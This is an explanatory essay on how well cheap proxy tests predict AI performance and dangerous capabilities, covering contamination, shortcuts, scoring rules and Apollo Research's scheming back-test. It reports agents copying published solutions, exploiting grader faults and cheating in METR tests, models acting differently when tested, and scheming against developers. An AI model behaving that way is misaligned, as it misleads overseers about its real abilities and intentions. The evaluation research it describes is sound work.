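Image recognition shows how a relation can hold for many designs and then fail. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models' accuracy on images like those they had trained on with their accuracy on different kinds of images. The two correlated strongly in tests that included everyday objects, satellite pictures and photographs of wild animals. The correlation held across architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. Researchers could therefore forecast a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images quite precisely from its accuracy on familiar ones.

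Miller and colleagues found exceptions, with weaker correlations for some artificially altered images and for a set of tissue images used to detect cancer. They suggest that the strength of the correlation may depend on how the new images change the relations among the features a model uses.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was a larger departure. Most earlier models in such comparisons had learned from a fixed set of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet and could then classify ImageNet's photographs without training on its labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compares CLIP with ResNet-101, a standard model. Both identified about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but on a set of sketches CLIP identified 60% and ResNet-101 identified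 25%.

The two models were equally accurate on photographs, but knowing their designs still helped a great deal in predicting their accuracy on sketches, so the transfer condition failed. A forecast of CLIP's accuracy on sketches based on ResNet-101 would have been 35 points too low. An underestimate like this is good news for someone who wants better image recognition, but it would be dangerous in a test meant to show that a system lacks a harmful ability.

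In 2022, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues ran experiments to find which part of CLIP's design was responsible, and concluded that it was mainly the more diverse training images rather than the use of captions. The earlier models had differed in many ways, but not in this one. A relation that has held through many changes of architecture may therefore still depend on something that all the calibration models share.

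### Changing one part of the design at a time

Song and colleagues acknowledge this kind of dependence in PACE, writing that its proposed uses "depend on the calibration models being representative of future models". Zhang and colleagues showed a proxy failing for stronger models, and CLIP is a demonstrated case of failure with new training data. For most of the design changes below, failure is only predicted from how the systems work.

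Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This could help more on short, difficult questions than on long tasks, where a system also has to gather information and keep track of its work. In the hypothetical example, suppose reasoning raises the proxy score from 70 to 85 and the target score from 43 to 50. The old formula would predict a target score of 56.5. Reasoning could instead help more on long tasks if it is most useful for recovering from mistakes, which short questions don't test.

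The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. BenchPress predicted their scores better than those of other models, but they made up 51 of the 82 models whose type was recorded, so it already had many examples of the design. For DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, its error was 7.2 points when five scores were known, the second largest among the 27 later models. BenchPress also had only 23 earlier models to learn from in that case, the fewest for any of the 27, which could explain the error as well as the new design could.

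Tools and memory can change performance on a long task without changing the proxy score. Notes may help a system remember a decision it made hours earlier, but they don't help it answer a single short question. The system's proxy score could stay at 70 while its target score rose from 43 to 60. This would violate what medical statisticians call *causal necessity*, which *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes as the requirement that a treatment can affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate. Tools can also raise the proxy score without improving performance on the long task, for example if a system with web access looks up the answers to the proxy's questions.

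Changing only the harness can have a large effect on a model's score. In an early example from OpenAI, GPT-4 solved about ten times as many SWE-bench tasks with a better harness. Suppose a new model in the hypothetical example scores 60 on the proxy with the harness that the calibration models used, and 80 with its developer's own harness. The formula would predict a target score of 34 from the first result and 52 from the second.

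The first forecast uses a score from the same harness as the scores behind the formula, but it may be too low if the model will do the job with its developer's harness. The second uses a score from the developer's harness, although the formula is based on scores from the other one.

The GPT-4 result shows that a score can depend heavily on the harness. It doesn't show that any particular proxy has failed, because forecasts would still be accurate if a new harness raised the proxy and target scores together along the old line. An evaluator would have to run both tests with both harnesses to find out whether that happens. Smaller harness effects matter too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work in which changing the harness moved scores by more than 5 points, which is more than BenchPress's typical error with five known scores.

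A proxy can also fail when a system is made of several agents, because a short test given to one agent doesn't show how well the group works together. Suppose ten copies of a model each attempt a task independently, and each has a 20% chance of success. If the group can always recognise a correct solution, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, but if it has to choose at random, its chance is still 20%. The models and their proxy scores are the same in both cases. Real groups will probably fall between these extremes, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and no checker is perfect.

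Researchers could give the proxy test to the whole group of agents instead of one member. That would measure how well the group checks answers, but a question that one agent can answer in a few seconds still wouldn't test how well the group divides up a large job, shares information or combines pieces of work that don't fit together.

New training data can make a proxy stop predicting its target, even without any visible change in how the system works. A developer may add many exercises that resemble the proxy, which raises the proxy score without a matching improvement on the target. This can happen even if the data contains none of the test's questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that a model may rank higher because it has had more exposure to the type of task, not because it is better. Such differences in training may already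 be visible in public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note other work that links one of the two patterns in their data to how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark uses.

One remedy, *train-before-test*, is to give every model the same practice on a task before comparing them. In earlier experiments, this made measurements of performance more consistent. But training the same model on different sets of reasoning exercises can produce substantially different scores, and a benchmark's official training set may not match its test. The training data for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, mostly involves reading comprehension. In specialised fields such as clinical decision-making, experts would have to write and label the exercises, which is expensive. *Test-time RL alignment* therefore proposes a version that needs no separate training set.

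Giving two models equal practice before a test makes their abilities easier to compare, but it isn't always right for a forecast. If a company plans to use a model without the extra practice, the model's score after practice could predict its performance on the job less well than its original score. An evaluator can check which score predicts better by comparing both with results on the target task.

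## What happens when systems are trained towards the test

A new design can unintentionally break the relation between a proxy and its target. Using the proxy to choose or train systems can also break it, because developers then have a reason to raise the score by whatever means work. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now call this *Goodhart's law*.

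Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing for a measure can make it a worse guide to the real goal. These often occur together. The examples here apply their categories to proxy tests.

| Form | How the link weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses favourable errors | The best scorer among 100 models was partly lucky |
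| Extremal | Scores enter a range where the old relation doesn't hold | An evaluator applies a formula fitted to weak models to a much stronger one |
| Causal | Someone acts on the score, or on one of its causes, and so changes its relation to the goal | A developer drills a model in multiple-choice questions |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A supplier tunes a product to the test that buyers use |

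Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal form with a teacher whose students take two correlated tests. Part of the correlation comes from differences in general test-taking skill. If the teacher trains that skill, the students differ less in it, so the correlation between the tests will probably fall even if everyone's scores improve.

### Why the top scorer is usually overrated

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of a model's ability on the target task, its skill at this kind of test, and luck. Test skill and luck are measured as differences from the average, and the figures are hypothetical.

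| Model | Ability | Test-specific skill | Luck | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | −2 | −3 | 57 |
| B | 58 | +1 | 0 | 59 |
| C | 55 | +6 | +4 | 65 |
| D | 50 | −4 | +2 | 48 |
| E | 45 | −1 | −3 | 41 |

The test is fair on average, since the errors in each column add up to zero. But an evaluator who picks the highest score gets model C, whose score is 10 points above its ability, and passes over two better models. Running the test many times would average out the luck and bring C's score down to about 61. C would still score highest, because repetition doesn't remove test-specific skill.

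The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 7 points across models, while test-specific skill and luck are independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 each. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(7² + 4² + 4²) = 9, and ability accounts for 49/81, or 60%, of any lead over the average. The best of 10 models would typically score 14 points above average, with about 5.5 of those points coming from luck and test-specific skill. The best of 100 would score 23 points above average, with about 9 of them coming from those errors.

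An evaluator who knows these proportions can multiply the lead by 0.60 to get an unbiased forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that the regressional form is the easiest to overcome because it can be corrected in this way. A regression of target scores on proxy scores makes the correction automatically, so picking the top scorer doesn't by itself make the regression's forecasts too high.

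Once the top scorers have been picked, the proxy is less useful for choosing among them. In this example, the correlation between score and ability is 0.78 across all models, but only 0.45 among the top tenth of scorers, whose scores are close together.

The regression can't correct for training towards the test. If a developer gives model B enough practice to add 20 points of test-specific skill, the model's proxy score rises from 59 to 79 while its ability stays at 58. The other models' results contain no evidence of this, because none of those models has had such practice.

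The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of errors (the discrepancies between measure and goal), and that long tails make harm more likely. Normally distributed errors have thin tails, so the highest scorers in the example are still much better than average. Errors are much larger when a flaw in the test gives full marks to any system that finds it.

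### Leaked items

*Contamination* means that a system's training data included a test's items or answers. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of contamination and the faulty tests described earlier.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a release of the software from around that time had added a setting with that name.

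OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every item over 15 turns, to see whether the three models would produce details they could only have learned in training. One judge model rated how much new information each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording from the task for at least some items.

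This is strong evidence that items had leaked, but weaker evidence of how much the leaks raised scores. OpenAI does not say how many items each model recalled. If leaks explain all 31 of GPT-5.2's unexpected successes, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, and leaks may also have helped with other items. The best score had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so leaks could plausibly account for much of that apparent progress.

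A leak's effect on a forecast depends on which test leaked. If items from the proxy leaked, the proxy score is too high and so is the forecast. If items from the target benchmark leaked, the proxy may seem to underestimate a model whose real ability it predicts correctly. If both leaked, the two scores may agree closely and still be poor evidence of how well a model would do the real job. PACE's hundred questions predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, so they may partly predict how much of that benchmark was in each model's training data.

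Test designers often add a *canary string*, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the test in their training data and remove it. OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese points out in Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that this doesn't work for items taken from public code, because the original projects don't contain the string. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, though these cost more.

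Developers can also check for overlap with test items before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A check like this covers only the new training tasks, so it can't detect test items that the model saw in earlier training.

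### Practice on the test's format

A model can also improve on a test by practising similar questions, without seeing the real ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task*. It includes adding question-and-answer material to the training data and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They don't consider it malpractice and doubt anyone could prevent it.

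The study, which first appeared in 2024, compared 56 models trained before or after November 2023, when developers were starting to report such practices. Newer models might be better simply because they used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is the computing used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point on the logarithmic scale where models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computing.

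That advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, as in train-before-test, with about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the differences almost disappeared.

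To find out whether leaked items could explain the original advantage, the researchers rewrote the questions in two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, as multiple-choice items. In the usual format of these benchmarks, the model never sees a list of options, and the evaluator takes whichever answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question.

| Benchmark and format | Difference between newer and older models (points) | After equal practice |
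|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, no listed options | 0.8 | – |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, no listed options | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, no listed options | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had a large advantage only when they had to choose an answer from a list. If they had memorised the questions, they should have done better in the original format too. Their higher MMLU scores therefore seem to reflect skill at multiple-choice tests more than greater knowledge.

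The researchers also reproduced the effect in an experiment. The older models trained on the practice material scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies without that training. The difference disappeared after both groups received equal practice. This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models because the researchers changed only the practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five harder benchmarks and with 36 chat and instruction-following models. But all 56 models in the main analysis were small or medium-sized by current standards, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way.

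*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a version that needs no separate training set. It trains each model on one randomly chosen benchmark item and then lets it practise on the rest. Before this practice, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. Afterwards, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

Developers have found more systematic ways to train towards tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that scores 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a classifier on those scores, and uses it to select documents from a much larger pool. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the benchmark examples (typically about 0.5, where 1 is the maximum), so a search for copied test items would probably not flag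 most of them.

Training towards a test can bring real improvement if the job involves the same skill. A model that has practised repairing thousands of bugs may well be better at repairing them on the job. Practising the short questions of a proxy test is less likely to improve performance on a long task.

### Shortcuts in the test's software

Tests for agents supply files, tools, web access and feedback, and any of these can contain an unintended way to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not analyze deliberate manipulation of a score because the models it studied weren't capable enough, but it warned that later systems might be. Recent agents do find and use unintended ways to score.

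In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that a test has *protocol validity* if a system can succeed only by using the ability the test is meant to measure. They accept that a shortcut distorted a score only if there is evidence that the test made the shortcut available, that the agent's work benefited from it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it doesn't count. They make an exception to the second requirement for faults in the grader, which may give full marks to an empty submission even if the agent had no strategy for exploiting them.

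They used a language model to look for this evidence in 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, the problem affected 331 of 494 successful runs (67.0%). In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The analysis left out failed runs, and the 331 are about a third of all 960 attempts. On AutoLab, which includes programming and optimisation problems, the problem affected 24 of 36 runs. In one task, an agent received full marks for reproducing the published best answer, with no sign that it had searched for a solution.

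The researchers found no such problem in five of the groups of runs. Four of those groups came from internal tests at Tencent, where several of them work, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the check. Five other groups, including the SWE-bench Verified runs, contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates can't be generalised to the whole benchmarks. People labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs and found copied solutions in 38, of which the language model had missed nine.

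In five cases, the researchers could estimate how much a shortcut inflated the score by subtracting the score without it from the score with it. The inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, compared with 0.403 for the rest. In another case, problems from an automatic generator followed a predictable pattern, and exploiting it raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Because these five cases were selected, they don't show how large the inflation usually is.

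Evaluators who detect a shortcut still have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

R&D World gives the model's 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

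| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, but within it under the other two.

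Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, but can understate what it could do if it didn't cheat. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model may not be able to do. Leaving out the cheating runs discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer notes. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and two of them are far above the 16 hours at which its tasks stop giving reliable results.

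Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that test results could then fail to predict how systems behave in real use.

### Ceiling effects

A proxy is *saturated* when most of the systems that evaluators want to compare score close to the maximum. This can happen without leaks or cheating, because the systems have improved. For example, three systems might all score 98% on a proxy but 30%, 55% and 80% on the target, and no formula could predict those differences from the identical proxy scores.

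In item response theory, an item gives little information about a model that is almost certain to pass it. If a model has a 98% chance of passing an item with discrimination 2, the item gives 2² × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08 units of information, compared with 1 unit if the chance were 50%. About 13 of the easier items are therefore needed to match one that the model has a 50% chance of passing. Faulty items also matter more when scores are close to 100%. A wrong answer key on 2% of items hardly affects a comparison between systems that score 40% and 60%, but it can determine the order of systems that score 97% and 98%.

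The ceiling can be well below 100%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 items. If no model could pass any of those without leaked information or a lucky guess, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The audit covered only 138 items, so faults in the other 362 could lower the ceiling, but some of the items it judged faulty may just be very difficult, which would raise it. Latent Space reports that the original designers of SWE-bench put the ceiling at 87% to 95%.

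In the interview, Glaese says that further gains of 0.1% have become almost meaningless. The benchmark has 500 items, so 0.1% is half an item. Glaese also says that the benchmark increasingly measures whether an agent can guess the name of a function. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". A harder replacement may not stay useful for long either, since OpenAI reports that leading scores on SWE-bench Pro passed 80% within eight months.

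### Repairing a robot simulator

In one robotics case, researchers measured how much predictive power a proxy test had lost, found a cause and largely fixed the problem. Researchers often test navigation software in simulated buildings because real robots are slow and can damage themselves. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) examined whether results in Habitat, a widely used simulator, predicted results on a real robot.

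Researchers laid out obstacles in a laboratory in three arrangements and scanned each to make a virtual copy. Nine navigation models then attempted the same 15 routes three times in the laboratory and three times in simulation, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

The researchers calculated the *Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient* (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores. If model i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages, then

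SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and on the real robot was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was higher, at 0.603, for SPL, a measure that also rewards short routes. Even so, three models with almost identical SPL scores in simulation (0.80 to 0.81) scored 0.58, 0.61 and 0.74 on the real robot.

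The models had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, which let it take shortcuts through space that it could not really cross. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, from none to the full amount in their noise model. The best combination was no sliding and no random error.

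| Measure | Original settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order by SPL (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine models they report results on. The correlation of 0.844 also has a wide confidence interval, from about 0.41 to 0.97, because it is based on only nine models. The change to sliding makes the simulator behave more like the real robot, so it is easier to trust than the change to random error. Real robots do make random errors when they move, and the researchers suggest that their noise model represented those errors badly.

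All the real runs took place in one room with one type of robot and cardboard obstacles. A test with new models in a different building would show whether the repaired simulator predicts performance more generally. Models trained in the repaired simulator might also learn to exploit a different flaw that these nine did not.

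## Using a proxy as a warning signal and keeping it calibrated

If a simulator ranks two navigation models in the wrong order, a robotics laboratory wastes some runs. Errors matter much more when a developer uses a quick proxy to decide whether to test an AI system for dangerous abilities. A full evaluation of whether a system could carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, can take weeks of expert work, so the developer may run one only if the system's proxy score reaches a set level, called the trigger.

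### Misses and false alarms

A *miss* occurs when a system scores below the trigger but would have reached the danger level in the full evaluation. A *false alarm* occurs when a system reaches the trigger but scores below the danger level in the full evaluation. Lowering the trigger makes misses rarer and false alarms more common.

A miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. The developer loses some weeks and the price of a full evaluation to a false alarm, but the evaluation reveals the mistake. If the proxy misses a danger, the developer has no full result to reveal the mistake and may release a dangerous system without the right safeguards.

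The chance of missing a dangerous system depends on the size of the proxy's errors as well as on its forecast. Suppose the formula predicts a target score of 40, the danger level is 50, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. The system would have to score 10 points, or 2.5 standard deviations, above its forecast to be dangerous, and the chance of that is 0.6%. If a new design raises the standard deviation to 10, the same 10-point gap is only one standard deviation, and the chance rises to 16%. The developer can't detect this increase from the test result, because the forecast is 40 in both cases.

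The developer can allow for larger errors with a *safety margin*, which is the gap between the danger level and the highest forecast it accepts without a full evaluation. The table shows the margin needed to keep the chance of a miss at or below 1% for any one system.

| Standard deviation of errors | Chance of a miss at a forecast of 40 | Highest acceptable forecast | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
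| 4 | 0.6% | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 4.8% | 36.0 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 26.7 | 23.3 |

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how the harm from a miss compares with the cost of a full evaluation. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, the evaluation is worth running whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 100, assuming that it always detects the danger and that the developer can then prevent the harm. For a catastrophe, the ratio could be far higher and the acceptable chance correspondingly lower.

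These chances are also too low if the standard deviation is estimated from only a few models. The 0.6% would become about 1.4% if the standard deviation came from a straight line fitted to 14 calibration models, and about 4.4% with five models. Both figures still assume that the new system's errors resemble those of the old ones.

### Apollo Research's back-test

A developer can check whether a warning test would have worked by comparing its past results with those of later, more direct tests. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes such a back-test. Apollo Research evaluates AI systems for *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals against the wishes of developers or users.

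In May 2024 Apollo Research designed *precursor* tests, which measure abilities that a system would probably need before it could scheme. One group of tasks required a model to reason about itself. In one task, the model had to write an email containing a word that a filter blocked, so it had to notice the filter and change it. The other group required the model to keep track of what somebody else knew. For example, it had to order supplies for a party without letting the user find out the sex of her baby. Apollo Research used these tests to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o.

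In December 2024 it published direct tests of how often a model deceives or undermines its developers or users after discovering that their goals differ from its own. The precursors were meant to give early warning rather than to save money, but anyone relying on them would face the same risk of misses and false alarms.

For the back-test, Apollo Research ran 22 models 100 times on every evaluation. Each task had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints in the harder ones. Apollo then looked for three signs that the precursors could have served as a warning.

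At each level of difficulty, the threshold analysis paired each of 10 possible triggers on the precursors with each of 10 danger levels on the direct tests. If both were set at 0.3, a model that scored 0.2 on the precursors and 0.4 on the direct tests would be a miss. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the danger level was so high (0.85 in one example) that hardly any model could have reached it. Many pairs in which the trigger was at least as high as the danger level produced misses. With 100 pairs to choose from and only 22 models, a few pairs would probably look good by chance.

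If the precursor abilities come first, models should score higher on the precursor tests than on the direct tests. In the ordering analysis, they mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones.

In the regression analysis, precursor scores explained little of the variation in direct scores. Predictions were better between the easy versions of the precursor and direct tests than between the medium or hard versions. Apollo Research notes that it could compare these combinations only with hindsight. In May 2024, nobody could have known which part of the direct tests would be easiest to predict.

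The hard precursors were misleading because they often depended on one unusual insight. Without a hint, a model had to suspect that something was altering its output, which almost never happens in normal use. Even very capable models often didn't check for this and scored 0, so a score of 0 was little evidence that a model couldn't scheme.

Apollo Research also compared both sets of tests with an index of general capability from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. The index correlated at 0.816 with the precursors and 0.412 with the direct tests, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. If general capability (the general factor) were the only link between the two sets, they would correlate at 0.816 × 0.412 = 0.34, and precursor scores would explain about 11% of the variance in direct scores. The precursors seem to have mainly measured how capable a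 model was, which is only a weak guide to whether it schemes.

One reason may be that the direct tests measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* found that more capable models schemed more often, but that the rates varied widely between tasks. Some critics doubt that the direct tests measure scheming at all. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the Oxford researcher Harry Mayne argues that scheming requires intent, so a model has to do it of its own accord. If he is right, the precursors failed to predict results that may not measure scheming.

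Apollo Research calls its analysis less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions from a small number of tests. It says that both sets of tests could be much better and that other precursors may not have the same problems. Even so, it considers the predictive power it found, low to medium depending on the analysis, clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions. It advises evaluators to try to build a test of the dangerous capability itself before settling for a precursor, though it acknowledges that this isn't always possible yet. It also encourages others to back-test their own evaluations.

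### A routine for re-checking a proxy

A back-test shows how a proxy performed on past systems. To find out whether the proxy still works, a developer has to keep comparing it with the full target as new systems arrive. A reasonable routine has six steps.

1. Set the rules before seeing any results. The developer writes down the danger level, the highest chance of a miss that it will accept, and the size of error that will make it refit or retire the proxy. A team with a release date approaching has a motive to explain away an awkward result.
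2. Choose a varied sample of new systems. The sample should include different architectures, training methods and harnesses, because a new design can break the transfer condition. It should also include systems that scored below the trigger. If only systems above the trigger get the full evaluation, the developer will discover false alarms but never a miss.
3. Record a forecast for each system, then run the full target on all of them. Writing the forecasts down first prevents anyone from adjusting the formula to fit the results.
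4. Track the errors separately for each design, to see whether the line has shifted or the scatter has widened.
5. Apply the rules. Refitting makes sense if the errors are consistent enough to correct, but the developer then has to test the new formula on systems that it didn't use for the refit. If the errors are so scattered that a safe trigger would flag nearly every system, the proxy no longer saves anything and the developer should retire it.
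6. Keep fresh private items. If a system does much better on old items than its results on private ones would suggest, it may have seen the old ones or practised for them. New items can be harder or easier than old ones, so the developer first needs to run both on some earlier systems to put them on the same scale.

The hypothetical results below show why the errors need tracking separately for each AI design. The danger level is again 50, and the errors usually have a standard deviation of 4 points.

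| System | Design | Forecast | Full result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 31 | 33 | +2 |
| B | Familiar | 44 | 41 | −3 |
| C | New | 28 | 35 | +7 |
| D | New | 36 | 45 | +9 |
| E | New | 40 | 48 | +8 |

No system reached the danger level, so a developer who only counted misses would find nothing wrong. But the three systems of the new design scored an average of 8 points above their forecasts. The standard error of an average of three is 4 / √3 = 2.3 points, so this is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. Suppose the developer refits the formula when the average error reaches two standard errors, and so adds 8 points to every forecast for the new design. If the old formula gives the next such system a forecast of 40, its corrected forecast is 48. Allowing for the uncertainty in the correction, the system has about a 33% chance of reaching 50, compared with 0.6% under the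 old formula.

Counting misses is a poor check because they should be rare. If a developer runs the full evaluation on 10 systems that scored below the trigger and finds none dangerous, the true share of dangerous systems among all those that score below it could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). The developer would need about 300 such results to lower that limit to 1%. Few developers have that many new systems, so they have to rely mostly on the size of the proxy's errors.

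Somebody should also read a sample of the runs. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a forum post, argues that the quick measures used in tests for scheming are unreliable in ways that people can see only by reading what the model did. For instance, someone reading the runs might have noticed that capable models were failing Apollo Research's hard precursors because they never looked for the filter.

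### Cheap tests in OpenAI's policies

OpenAI gives inexpensive tests a formal role in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires at each level. Because releases are frequent, the framework calls for "scalable" evaluations, with periodic "deeper dives" to validate them. The deeper dives resemble the full evaluations in the routine above. This policy may change soon, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting it.

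OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its scalable evaluations as measuring proxies. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a new tier of risk. Such a score isn't proof, so the company also considers other evidence, such as human experts' attempts to get dangerous results from the model and expensive tests by outsiders. A low score on some of the evaluations can help rule out the new tier.

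This approach handles false alarms sensibly, but it relies heavily on low scores, which is where misses occur. A low score can rule out danger only if dangerous systems rarely get one. Apollo Research's hard precursors did not meet this condition. OpenAI partly allows for the problem by treating a single capability measurement as a lower bound and by adding safety margins. The framework's section on accepting risk doesn't give the size of those margins or an acceptable miss rate.

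OpenAI has applied the precautionary part of this policy. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early evaluations and expert assessments of its Astra model, it "cannot rule out" the highest level of cyber capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not yet classified Astra at that level. OpenAI still paused any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements while its evaluations continued. Because a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm, it is reasonable to act on a preliminary result even if the final result turns out to be lower.

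### What the EU code allows

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by criteria such as time, computing power, stage of development or access to tools. The evaluations don't have to meet the code's standards for rigour, but the results can prompt a deeper assessment.

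Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, although they may reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A proxy test can therefore bring the full assessment forward, but a low score doesn't remove the need for one. This limits the damage if the proxy test misses a danger, because the assessment before release would still find it. Until then, the developer might be using the model internally.

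The code does let cheap tests reduce scrutiny in one situation. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed one if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, safeguards or other characteristics could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

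Developers also have to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation.

The condition about known differences addresses the risk that a new design will change the relation between proxy and target, which makes it stronger than a rule based on scores alone. But developers may not know which differences matter, so they could meet the condition in good faith and still miss an important one. With CLIP, researchers worked out which differences mattered only afterwards.

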